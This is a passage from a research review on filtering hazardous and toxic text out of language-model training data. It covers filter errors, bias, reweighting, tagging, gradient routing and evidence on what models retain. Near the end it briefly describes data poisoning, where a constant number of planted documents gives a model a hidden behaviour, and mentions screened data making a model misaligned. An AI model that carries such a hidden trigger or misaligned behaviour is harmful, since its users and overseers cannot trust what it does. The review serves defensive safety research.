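Still, O'Brien and colleagues had some reason to expect filtering to work for biology, because precise facts tend to come from a small subset of documents. They suspect that it works less well for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. They tested two small models from earlier research, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to give harmful answers than the unfiltered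 one, and it was more likely to comply when a prompt contained examples of harmful answers.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out because it depends heavily on ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and the company can't recall it afterward. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot's announcement came amid growing fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking.

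Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows the general stage. As this training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced the skill to security content in the general data for an intermediate stage of training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot removed both but kept general programming tasks.

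The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice. The middle column below shows the scores reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), and the right-hand column shows how many tasks each score would represent if the test had 21.

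| Model | Tasks solved | Out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21. If there were only 21, the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Even if the whole drop is real, the model kept most of its new skill, since the removal eliminated 9.5 of the 57.2 points it had gained over Kimi K3.

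The result also provides little evidence about classifiers, because neither Maier nor Constantin reports how Moonshot found the security material. Moonshot might have used a classifier or a keyword list, or dropped whole datasets. The removal may have missed relevant text, or the remaining programming data may have been enough to teach most of the skill. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what Moonshot removed and what it missed.

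### What other developers disclose

OpenAI's *gpt-oss* report describes filtering the pretraining data for the company's open-weight models to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge. OpenAI reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. This saves work, but the old cut-offs may not suit a new corpus. The gpt-oss corpus focuses on science, mathematics and programming, so harmless technical text could make up a larger share of what the filters flag.

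OpenAI also cut several biology datasets to about half their size, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). If it sampled at random, it needed no classifier but lost harmless biology at the same rate as hazardous biology. Halving a dataset may also leave much of its knowledge in place, because important facts often appear in more than one document.

Descriptions of the companies' flagship models are vaguer. OpenAI's *GPT-5* mentions filtering to maintain data quality and reduce potential risks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists deduplication and classification among the methods for cleaning and filtering the training data, and Anthropic describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in similar terms. "Classification" could mean a filter for weapons knowledge, a spam filter or a language identifier.

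Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards must therefore work outside the model, and any filtering Anthropic did on the training data affected both versions equally.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at what leading developers had published about filtering harmful text from pretraining data. No developer gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, by what method or how it had judged the filtering's success. Stella Biderman, a co-author of the paper, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that companies keep these details private for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

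Few published error rates exist, and they come from test sets. Moonshot's comparison measures the effect on the model but not the errors in selecting the data.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure their filters' accuracy on the real corpus because labelling large amounts of data is difficult. Sampling by score range would require fewer labels, but expert labels are expensive. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

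## What wrongly removed text costs the model

The damage from false positives depends on how many documents about each subject remain. Deleting one newspaper article about anthrax in cattle does a language model almost no harm if thousands of other pages explain how the spores survive in soil. If the filter removes most of those pages too, the model may never learn this.

### Fewer documents, fewer correct answers

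Kandpal and colleagues tested models from 2022 on trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, answered from memory. Its accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000.

On another set of questions, human annotators who could read the background text did best on the facts covered by the fewest documents. This suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder.

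To test the effect directly, the researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then sampled 100 trivia questions from each tenfold range of document counts and deleted every matching document, about 30% of the corpus. A new model trained on the rest did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. It did only slightly worse on those that had lost few, because the original model had already got most of them wrong.

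The new model also trained for 30% fewer steps, and no comparison model was trained on C4 with a random 30% missing. The shorter training probably explains little of the drop. If BLOOM's curve applies, losing a random 30% of the documents about a fact would lower the score by only about 1.5 points.

Newer models still depend on document counts. Nishida and colleagues found a positive correlation between an entity's frequency and accuracy in all ten models whose training data they could search, including one with 32 billion parameters. In the OLMo 2 family, the part of this correlation not explained by the frequency of the particular name fell from 0.13 in the smallest model to 0.06 in the largest. It didn't fall with size in the Pythia family, so it's unclear whether larger models depend less on frequency.

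Gottesman and colleagues counted more carefully, using their tagged copy of Wikipedia to find passages that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. The number of these passages predicted accuracy better than the page views of either. Their models answered 7.4% of all questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. Larger models did better on facts found in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones.

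The number of passages that contain a fact doesn't fully determine whether a model learns it. The same models learned some facts from fewer than ten passages and forgot others that they had seen over a thousand times. For common facts, they were more likely to answer correctly when the passages named both entities instead of using words such as "he".

### Even and concentrated losses

BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points over three tenfold increases in documents, or 10 points for each. If a filter removes a share x of the documents about a topic, the expected loss in accuracy on that topic is therefore roughly

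loss = 10 × log₁₀(1 / (1 − x)) percentage points

| Share of a topic's documents removed | Loss on that topic |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 3 points |
| 90% | 10 points |
| 99% | 20 points |

Suppose two hypothetical filters each wrongly remove about 8% of a corpus. The first removes 8% of the documents on every topic, and the model loses 0.4 points on each. The second removes 90% of the documents on one topic in eleven and none on the others. The model loses 10 points on the affected topics, or 0.9 points on average across all topics. The damage therefore depends more on which documents are wrongly removed than on how many, and a developer who looks only at the average score could mistake either loss for noise. When O'Brien and colleagues removed about 8% of their documents with a keyword list, the model's average score on general knowledge hardly changed, but that average can't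 show what the model lost in harmless microbiology.

In practice, errors cluster in particular kinds of text. C4's blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English, and the audit by Stranisci and colleagues found high flag rates for mentions of women. The model would lose 2.4 points on a fact that appeared only in documents with a 42% removal rate.

The arithmetic assumes that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the count, which is only roughly true, and it takes the slope from one model on one set of trivia questions. Errors in entity tagging could make the true slope steeper or shallower. The arithmetic also assumes that the deleted documents were as informative as the rest. The loss would be larger if the filter removed detailed explanations and left passing mentions, and smaller if it removed near-copies. The formula fails when no documents remain, and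 it applies to models that answer from memory. Kandpal and colleagues found that systems that look up documents before answering still depend somewhat on these counts, but less so.

Other parts of the corpus can also make up for removed text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* removed one source at a time from the Pile, an open corpus with 22 sources, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version. Removing medical papers, 15% of the data, lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8% and the average over all subjects by 1.2%. This fits the idea that the loss is concentrated in the removed subject. But removing academic papers, 13% of the data, raised scores on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9%. Web pages apparently contained much of the same information. Many of these questions came with a passage to read, so they test memory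 less directly than trivia questions do.

### Filtering toxic text before training

Toxicity filters give the most direct evidence, because several groups have trained models with and without them. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents that Perspective scored above a cut-off. The table gives each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The last column shows how often Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt as toxic.

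| Cut-off | Documents kept | Loss on the least toxic text | Loss on the most toxic text | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 17% |

These cut-offs are very low. Perspective's scores are meant to be calibrated probabilities, so a cut-off of 0.05 makes sense only if keeping a toxic document is 19 times as bad as losing a harmless one. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, so by those scores nearly everything the strictest filter removed was more likely harmless than toxic.

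The mildest filter removed 15% of the documents. It barely changed the loss on the least toxic text but caused 60% of the total rise in loss on the most toxic text.

The strictest filter did broader damage. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The model predicted text about as well as a model a third its size trained on unfiltered data. Welbl and colleagues didn't train a model on a random 22% of C4, the same share the filter kept, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from which documents were removed and how much from having less data.

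Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for text about some groups than others. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Afterwards it did worse on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and its loss rose the most. Tweets in African American English were already harder to predict than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

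*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* used the same scoring service with cut-offs closer to normal practice, on a version of C4 without its blocklist:

| Cut-off | Data kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Reversed, removing the least toxic text | 92% | +1.7% |

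Models trained on more heavily filtered text generated less toxic text but were worse at recognising it, even after further training on labelled examples. The model trained with the reversed filter recognised it best on every test. Filtering toxic text out of a corpus could therefore make a model worse at content moderation.

The toxicity filter more likely lowered question-answering scores by removing good text than by reducing volume alone. C4's high-toxicity documents were 2.5 times as long as average and scored higher for quality than its low-toxicity ones. A quality filter raised the average by 1.2% even though it kept only 73% of the same corpus. The researchers trained only one model per cut-off, so differences of a few tenths of a percent mean little.

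By contrast, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) suggests that at a smaller scale, removing text hurts performance because the model has less to train on. Removing every toxic sentence from a small corpus, 3.39% of the total, lowered performance slightly. Removing as many non-toxic sentences lowered it by the same amount, although only removing the toxic ones reduced the model's bias.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

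In all these experiments, the filtered model had less text to learn from. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided this by keeping the amount of clean text constant. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, from 0% to 25% of the corpus. They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. The table compares the models' toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, on Toxigen, a set of prompts about minority groups.

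| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. The 4chan model was more toxic before treatment and less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues think it had formed a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which made the behaviour easier to suppress. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity did recognise toxic text slightly more accurately when 4chan was in the corpus.

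The result with strong steering looks better than it is, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than the clean model's. Weaker steering allows a fairer comparison. The 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with medium steering (16.3 against 28.3) and predicted text better. Adding more than 10% 4chan text raised the steered models' toxicity again. Li and colleagues also report that, with strong steering, 38.5% of deliberate attacks succeeded against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, but with only 200 attack prompts the difference could be chance.

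This experiment used 4chan text that a toxicity filter would be right to flag. It suggests that even a filter with no false positives can make a model worse. It can't show how much worse a model gets when a filter removes harmless pages about minority groups, because 4chan has few such pages.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on harmful requests in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text for safety from 0 to 5 and trained one model only on text with the safest score. After safety training and then unrelated training on mathematics problems, this model complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on all of the text.

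Removing a body of knowledge may affect a model differently from removing toxic language. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that after the researchers removed individual medical tokens from the corpus, models could learn to refuse medical questions at least as well as an unfiltered model. To refuse a subject, a model only has to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. Recognising toxicity is harder because abusive and harmless sentences share many words. But when the researchers removed whole medical documents, the models generalised poorly from the same refusal training, so the effect also depends on whether developers remove tokens or documents.

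### Detoxifying a model that already exists

Developers can also correct the trained model or its output instead of changing the corpus. People often cite studies of these methods as evidence about training filters, although the methods remove no text from the corpus. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four of them on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments, two steered its word choices, and the fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

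One steering method, PPLM, multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. The other, GeDi, did more damage as the correction was strengthened. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. At GeDi's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowd workers also found that the corrected models strayed from the topic more when the prompt was in African American English.

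Xu and colleagues trace this to labelled comments in which dialect and identity words correlate with the label "toxic". Corpus filters often learn from the same kind of comments, so the study indirectly supports the worry about these filters. It doesn't show how much a model loses when a filter deletes text before training.

Welbl and colleagues compared filtering the training data with filtering the output on the same model. Their output filter generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier scored as safe, or the safest of the four if none did. With this filter, 5% of harmless prompts led to at least one toxic output in 25, compared with 17% for the strictest training filter. Using both reduced the figure to 1%. The output filter did better even though the training filter selected documents using Perspective, the same classifier that scored the results.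 Output filtering also leaves the model's knowledge intact, which is an advantage when the aim is to reduce toxic language but not when it is to keep the model from knowing about weapons. Human raters found that most of the outputs Perspective still scored as very toxic after strong correction weren't toxic at all, so some of the remaining differences may not matter to readers.

### Reweighting what remains

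A developer who has already filtered a corpus can give more weight to the kinds of text that lost the most. In the best-documented case, which concerns images, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) described filters that removed violent and sexual pictures from an image generator's training data. OpenAI set the cut-offs to catch nearly all such pictures because it thought teaching a model new things later would be easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, most of which broke no rule.

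Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6% less frequent. An earlier model trained on unfiltered images had drawn mostly men when asked for "a ceo", and one trained on the filtered images drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that sexualised pictures of women in the data and bias in the classifiers both contributed to the shift.

To correct the balance, OpenAI trained another classifier to tell whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, showing it equal numbers of each. The weight of each remaining image is

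weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

OpenAI illustrates reweighting with a dataset of half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog. A calibrated classifier would give a dog a 60% chance of coming from the unfiltered set and a cat about 43%. The weights are then 1.5 for dogs and 0.75 for cats, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance. On the real data, reweighting cut the changes for "woman" and "man" to about 1%.

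Reweighting depends on calibration more than the filter itself does, because each weight is the classifier's odds. If the true probability is 0.8 but the classifier gives 0.9, the weight becomes 9 instead of 4. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier so that it would pick up broad categories rather than the filter's exact rule, but OpenAI doesn't report how well calibrated the probabilities were.

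If a filter removes 90% of the pages on a topic, reweighting the remaining pages by a factor of ten restores the topic's share of the training data, but it doesn't recover information that appeared only in the deleted pages. Filtering also skews what remains toward the items the filter scored as least suspicious. For example, pictures of women that pass a filter for sexual images may be a narrow sample of pictures of women.

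### Tagging or rewriting instead of deleting

Tagging suspicious text leaves it in the corpus, so a false positive doesn't remove any facts. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe passages, up to 5% of their length. When the model generated text, a search procedure discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker.

They had already added other material to the safest web text, and tested each addition after the same unrelated mathematics training:

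| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of less safe text | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus text explaining why things are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus warning markers | about 8% |

The markers had to be present from the start. When the researchers introduced them only after pretraining, about 30% of requests succeeded. Some of the final gain may come from the search procedure, and every row of the table from the third on contains a lot of newly written text, so it doesn't compare tagging with deletion alone. Scores on standard knowledge tests stayed close to those of the model trained on everything.

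Li and colleagues tried two older tagging methods that label each text with its toxicity. Toxigen scores fell by about half, from 41.4 to 22.0 with one method and 19.0 with the other. On a second set of prompts they fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1, so how well tagging works depends on the prompts.

Tagging errors cause a different kind of harm. If the classifier marks ordinary text in African American English as unsafe, the model will still learn from that text but will avoid writing like it, much as the detoxified GPT-2 did. Rewriting has a similar weakness. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, a Llama model rewrote the toxic sentences. Performance rose slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because Llama's own style and biases entered the corpus.

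Neither marking nor rewriting suits hazardous knowledge. A model learns the same biology from a passage on making a pathogen more dangerous whether or not the passage is marked, and rewriting the passage makes it safe only if the dangerous details are removed.

### A second, more precise classifier

When developers need to delete text, they can use a second classifier to check what the first one flagged. This worked for O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter but not for Anthropic's weapons filter. If a second classifier checked the documents flagged in the earlier table of 10,000, and cleared 90% of the harmless ones and mistakenly cleared 10% of the toxic ones, precision would rise from 40% to 86% and recall would fall from 80% to 72%.

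If both classifiers share the same bias, the gain is smaller for the people whose text the filter removes most. In the earlier dialect example, 90 of the 120 false positives were in a minority dialect. If the second classifier clears 27 of the 30 others but only 18 of those 90, false positives fall from 120 to 75. The share of harmless dialect text that the filter removes falls only from 18% to 14%, while the error rate on other harmless text falls by 90%. A developer who checked only overall precision would see an improvement and miss that almost all the remaining false positives are in one dialect.

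## What missed text leaves in the model

Suppose a training corpus has 410 million documents and 0.5% of them, or 2.05 million, are hazardous. A filter with 98.2% recall, which O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list reached on test papers, would miss about 37,000 of the hazardous documents. A filter with 90% recall would miss about 205,000. Recall on a real corpus is hard to estimate, so a developer may not know which number is closer to the truth.

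Whether 37,000 documents can teach a model something dangerous depends partly on how often they repeat the same facts. If a fact appears in ten hazardous documents and the filter's misses are independent, the chance that at least one document survives is 17% at 98.2% recall and 65% at 90% recall. A fact that appears in 1,000 documents would survive in about 18 of them at the higher recall and 100 at the lower. But real misses aren't independent. If all ten documents are forum posts of a kind the classifier doesn't recognise, all ten may survive.

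BLOOM's accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. If the same rate applies to filtering, a filter with 90% recall would lower a model's accuracy on hazardous questions by roughly 10 points, and one with 98.2% recall would lower it by roughly 17. With the 98.2% filter, a model that would otherwise have answered half the questions correctly would still answer about a third correctly.

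A model may show some unwanted behaviour even if the filter missed nothing. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained only on images that a filter had labelled safe still produced unsafe pictures. The paper suggests that the models combine elements of individually safe images. It argues that missed images can't explain the result, because a majority vote labelled only 1.0% of the 7.85 million admitted images unsafe. But 1.0% is still 78,500 images, so the low percentage alone doesn't rule out missed images as a cause. Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a language model misaligned.

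### Medicine as a harmless stand-in

Models small enough for repeated experiments know so little about weapons that a test couldn't show whether filtering had reduced that knowledge. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* therefore uses medicine as a stand-in. Rathi and Radford tried to remove knowledge of symptoms, treatments, drugs and viruses but keep the rest of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for educational value, and gave larger models proportionally more text.

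They compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens. A token classifier has to use context, because "virus" can be a medical word or a computing word. The researchers got their training labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 and labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. A small classifier trained on these labels had an F1 of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for one built on ModernBERT, the model that O'Brien and colleagues used.

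Even a good document filter lets through a lot of medical text. The token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents, but the document classifier flagged only 18%. So at least 59% of documents would have passed the document filter with apparently medical text in them, although some of those tokens are probably labelling errors. In the flagged documents, only half the tokens were medical. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on text filtered to different degrees, and found that token filtering hurt performance in biology less than document filtering did for the same drop in medicine.

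The researchers also estimated how much compute it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, it would take about 1/30 as much compute to match the document-filtered version and less than 1/7,000 as much to match the token-filtered version. Compute in this series grows roughly with the square of model size, so the document-filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model was about as good as one with 22 million.

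The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the 30. If the unfiltered models started at 61 million parameters, the smallest used about 1/900 as much compute as the largest. The 7,000 estimate would then depend on extending the curve well below the smallest model Rathi and Radford trained for comparison.

Exam scores missed some of the medical knowledge left after filtering. All the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but the document-filtered model correctly suggested anticoagulants when asked how to treat a blood clot in an artery. A token-filtered model described the clot as an infection and attributed botulism to bullying and social media. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also scored near chance on questions without answer options, but they may still have retained some knowledge of the subject.

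*DETER* repeated the comparison with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. At the largest size, document filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27, and token filtering raised it by 3.04. Token filtering also raised the loss on biology questions more, by 1.01 compared with 0.44. Its increases were larger by nearly the same factor in both subjects, which suggests that token filtering is stronger but not much more selective.

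When Rathi and Radford began filtering only after 40% of training, the filter was about a tenth as effective as filtering from the start. A developer who discovers missed text partway through training can therefore recover only part of the benefit by removing it from the remaining data.

### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. To test how much accuracy matters, they flipped some of its decisions at random, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some ordinary tokens came out. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of error. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but further errors made little difference once it was high.

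Simple arithmetic suggests a reason. The table shows the effect of flipping a growing share of the decisions that the filter with 98.2% recall made about the 2.05 million hazardous documents.

| Decisions flipped at random | Hazardous documents missed | Number left in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8% | 37,000 |
| 10% | 11.4% | 235,000 |
| 20% | 21.1% | 432,000 |
| 30% | 30.7% | 630,000 |
| 40% | 40.4% | 827,000 |

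The first 10% of flips multiplies the number of missed documents by more than six, and the next 10% less than doubles it. If a model's knowledge grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, as BLOOM's roughly did, the first mistakes add the most unwanted knowledge.

Real classifiers don't make mistakes at random, though. If a filter misses 10% of hazardous text at random, the model trains on a tenth of the text on every hazardous topic, but if the misses are systematic, it might train on everything on one topic and almost nothing on the others. The experiment with random flips therefore probably understates how well filtering works for topics the classifier recognises and overstates how well it works for topics it overlooks.

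For dangerous knowledge, the overlooked topics matter more, because one complete set of instructions could be worse than fragments of many. A systematic error also leaves whole passages in the data, which probably teach a model more than the scattered tokens left by random flips. The experiment is therefore more likely to understate the danger of a given error rate than to overstate it.

Rathi and Radford tested one kind of systematic error, in the labels used to train the classifier. They trained a weak classifier on a very small model, then trained a stronger one on the weak one's labels. The stronger token classifier was more accurate than its weak labeller, but the stronger document classifier was less accurate than its labeller. Flawed labels therefore seem more harmful for document filters. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse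 than those trained on labels for individual tokens.

### Buying recall with a lower cut-off

A developer with a weak classifier can lower the cut-off until the classifier catches nearly all hazardous documents. In an invented example with the same 410 million documents, a classifier at its usual cut-off catches 90% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 2% of the others. At a much lower cut-off, it catches 99% and wrongly flags 20%. The number of hazardous documents missed falls from 205,000 to 20,500, but the number of harmless documents removed rises from 8 million to 82 million. The developer loses about 400 more harmless documents for each additional hazardous one caught.

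Rathi and Radford think aggressive filtering can be worthwhile if the model is large enough. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the unwanted text but leaves some of everything else, and a large model can learn other subjects from what is left. In their experiment, more aggressive filtering gave a better combination of poor prediction on medical text and good prediction on general text, as long as the models were also made larger. At any given size, it also made the models worse at predicting non-medical text.

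However, the experiment varied the cut-off of its best classifier, so the claim that a low cut-off can compensate for a poor classifier is an inference. It should hold only if the poor classifier still ranks most hazardous text above most harmless text.

### Confining missed text to a removable part

Another approach is to control where in the network the model learns from hazardous text that gets through the filter. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each text, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter, and the text can change parameters throughout the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed reserving a small part of the network for unwanted knowledge. Text labelled as hazardous adjusts the reserved part and has little or no effect on selected layers elsewhere. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part.

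The method keeps flagged text in the corpus because training on it helps the reserved part predict similar text that the classifier missed. Once the reserved part can predict virology, for example, an unlabelled virology paper produces smaller errors, and the rest of the network has less to learn from it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

The researchers tested the idea on a model with 28 million parameters and a set of children's stories. They treated the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland as unwanted, and left some of these unlabelled. Whenever labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict unwanted stories than filtering did. The advantage remained after they retrained the models on 64 of the unwanted stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and the more text they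 routed, the worse it became.

A competing method that gave labelled stories a separate module failed unless every story had a label. That module didn't process unlabelled stories, so it couldn't learn from them.

In a larger test with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved part at first raised the loss more on ordinary web pages (by 1.94) than on virology papers (by 1.69). The researchers then trained the model briefly on web pages to repair the damage, and then on two virology papers to try to restore the knowledge. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology and 0.03 higher on web pages. The virology result barely changed when the researchers ignored the 20 routed tokens, which suggests that the method had affected more than those tokens.

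Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a successor called selective gradient masking. It sorts text into three groups and treats each differently:

- Text that the classifier confidently calls unwanted adjusts only the reserved part.
- Text that it confidently calls harmless trains the network with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest learns to work without it.
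- Uncertain or unlabelled text trains the whole network in the usual way.

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They hid the labels of 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. However, the method made the model worse at English than filtering did. When 1% of the Spanish labels were missing, the model finished training about as good at English as a filtered model that was 80% of the way through.

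The second test used Wikipedia text, the natural errors of an existing topic classifier, and a model with 254 million parameters. The table shows how much training compute each method in effect wasted on each subject. A figure of 95% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5% of the compute. A negative figure means the model did better than an ordinary one, because it spent more of its training on that subject.

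| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Also remove medicine, chemistry and environment | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Selective gradient masking removed the most biology and preserved more of the related subjects than the stricter filter did. But filtering also removed most of the biology, and did so without reducing general knowledge. Recovering the lost biology took 92 million tokens of retraining after either gradient masking or strict filtering, and 85 million after the milder filter. Gradient masking's advantage over filtering was therefore much smaller on realistic data than in the test with Spanish.

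Spanish is also easy to separate from English, because most of its words are different. Shilov and colleagues hid labels at random, so the labelled Spanish closely resembled the unlabelled Spanish. A technician's forum post that a classifier misses might have little in common with the virology papers it flags, so the reserved part of the model might not absorb it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence, from a later stage of training, that a variant of gradient routing can suppress even bad behaviour that the detector always misses.

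In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When only part of the data was labelled, deleting a module removed far more of the unwanted ability than filtering did. A developer could also leave a module in place for trusted users, which would reduce the harm from wrongly flagged text.

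Besides filtering the flagged documents out of ordinary training, *DETER* periodically trained the model to predict the most medical ones badly. At 1.03 billion parameters, an attacker would need 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to restore the model's ability to predict medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Both amounts are tiny compared with the original training data. Missed documents still teach the model medicine, and this method can counteract them only if its effect spreads beyond the flagged documents. *DETER* didn't vary the quality of the classifier, so it doesn't show how much the classifier's mistakes matter.

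### Whether larger models need more accurate filters

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to the largest they tested, which had 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters and also found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects as size increased. The gap on other subjects stayed small.

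Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need increasingly accurate filters, because they can learn from fewer examples. They cite Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that a roughly constant number of planted documents can give a model a hidden behaviour, whatever the size of the model and corpus. This is a reason to worry about small amounts of missed text, but a simple behaviour repeated in every planted document is probably easier to learn than a body of scientific knowledge. Gottesman and colleagues' larger models were hardly any better than their smaller ones at facts found in fewer than 100 passages.

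Both sides could be right, because they measure different things. Rathi and Radford measured how far a filtered model falls behind an unfiltered one. Their filtered models still improved on medical text with more training, but more slowly. Suppose a filtered model needs 30 times as much compute to match an unfiltered one, and this factor rises to 100 when the developer uses 100 times as much compute. The filter now looks more effective, but the new filtered model is as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with the original compute, while the old one only matched an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of it. For misuse, how much the model knows matters more than how far it trails an unfiltered one.

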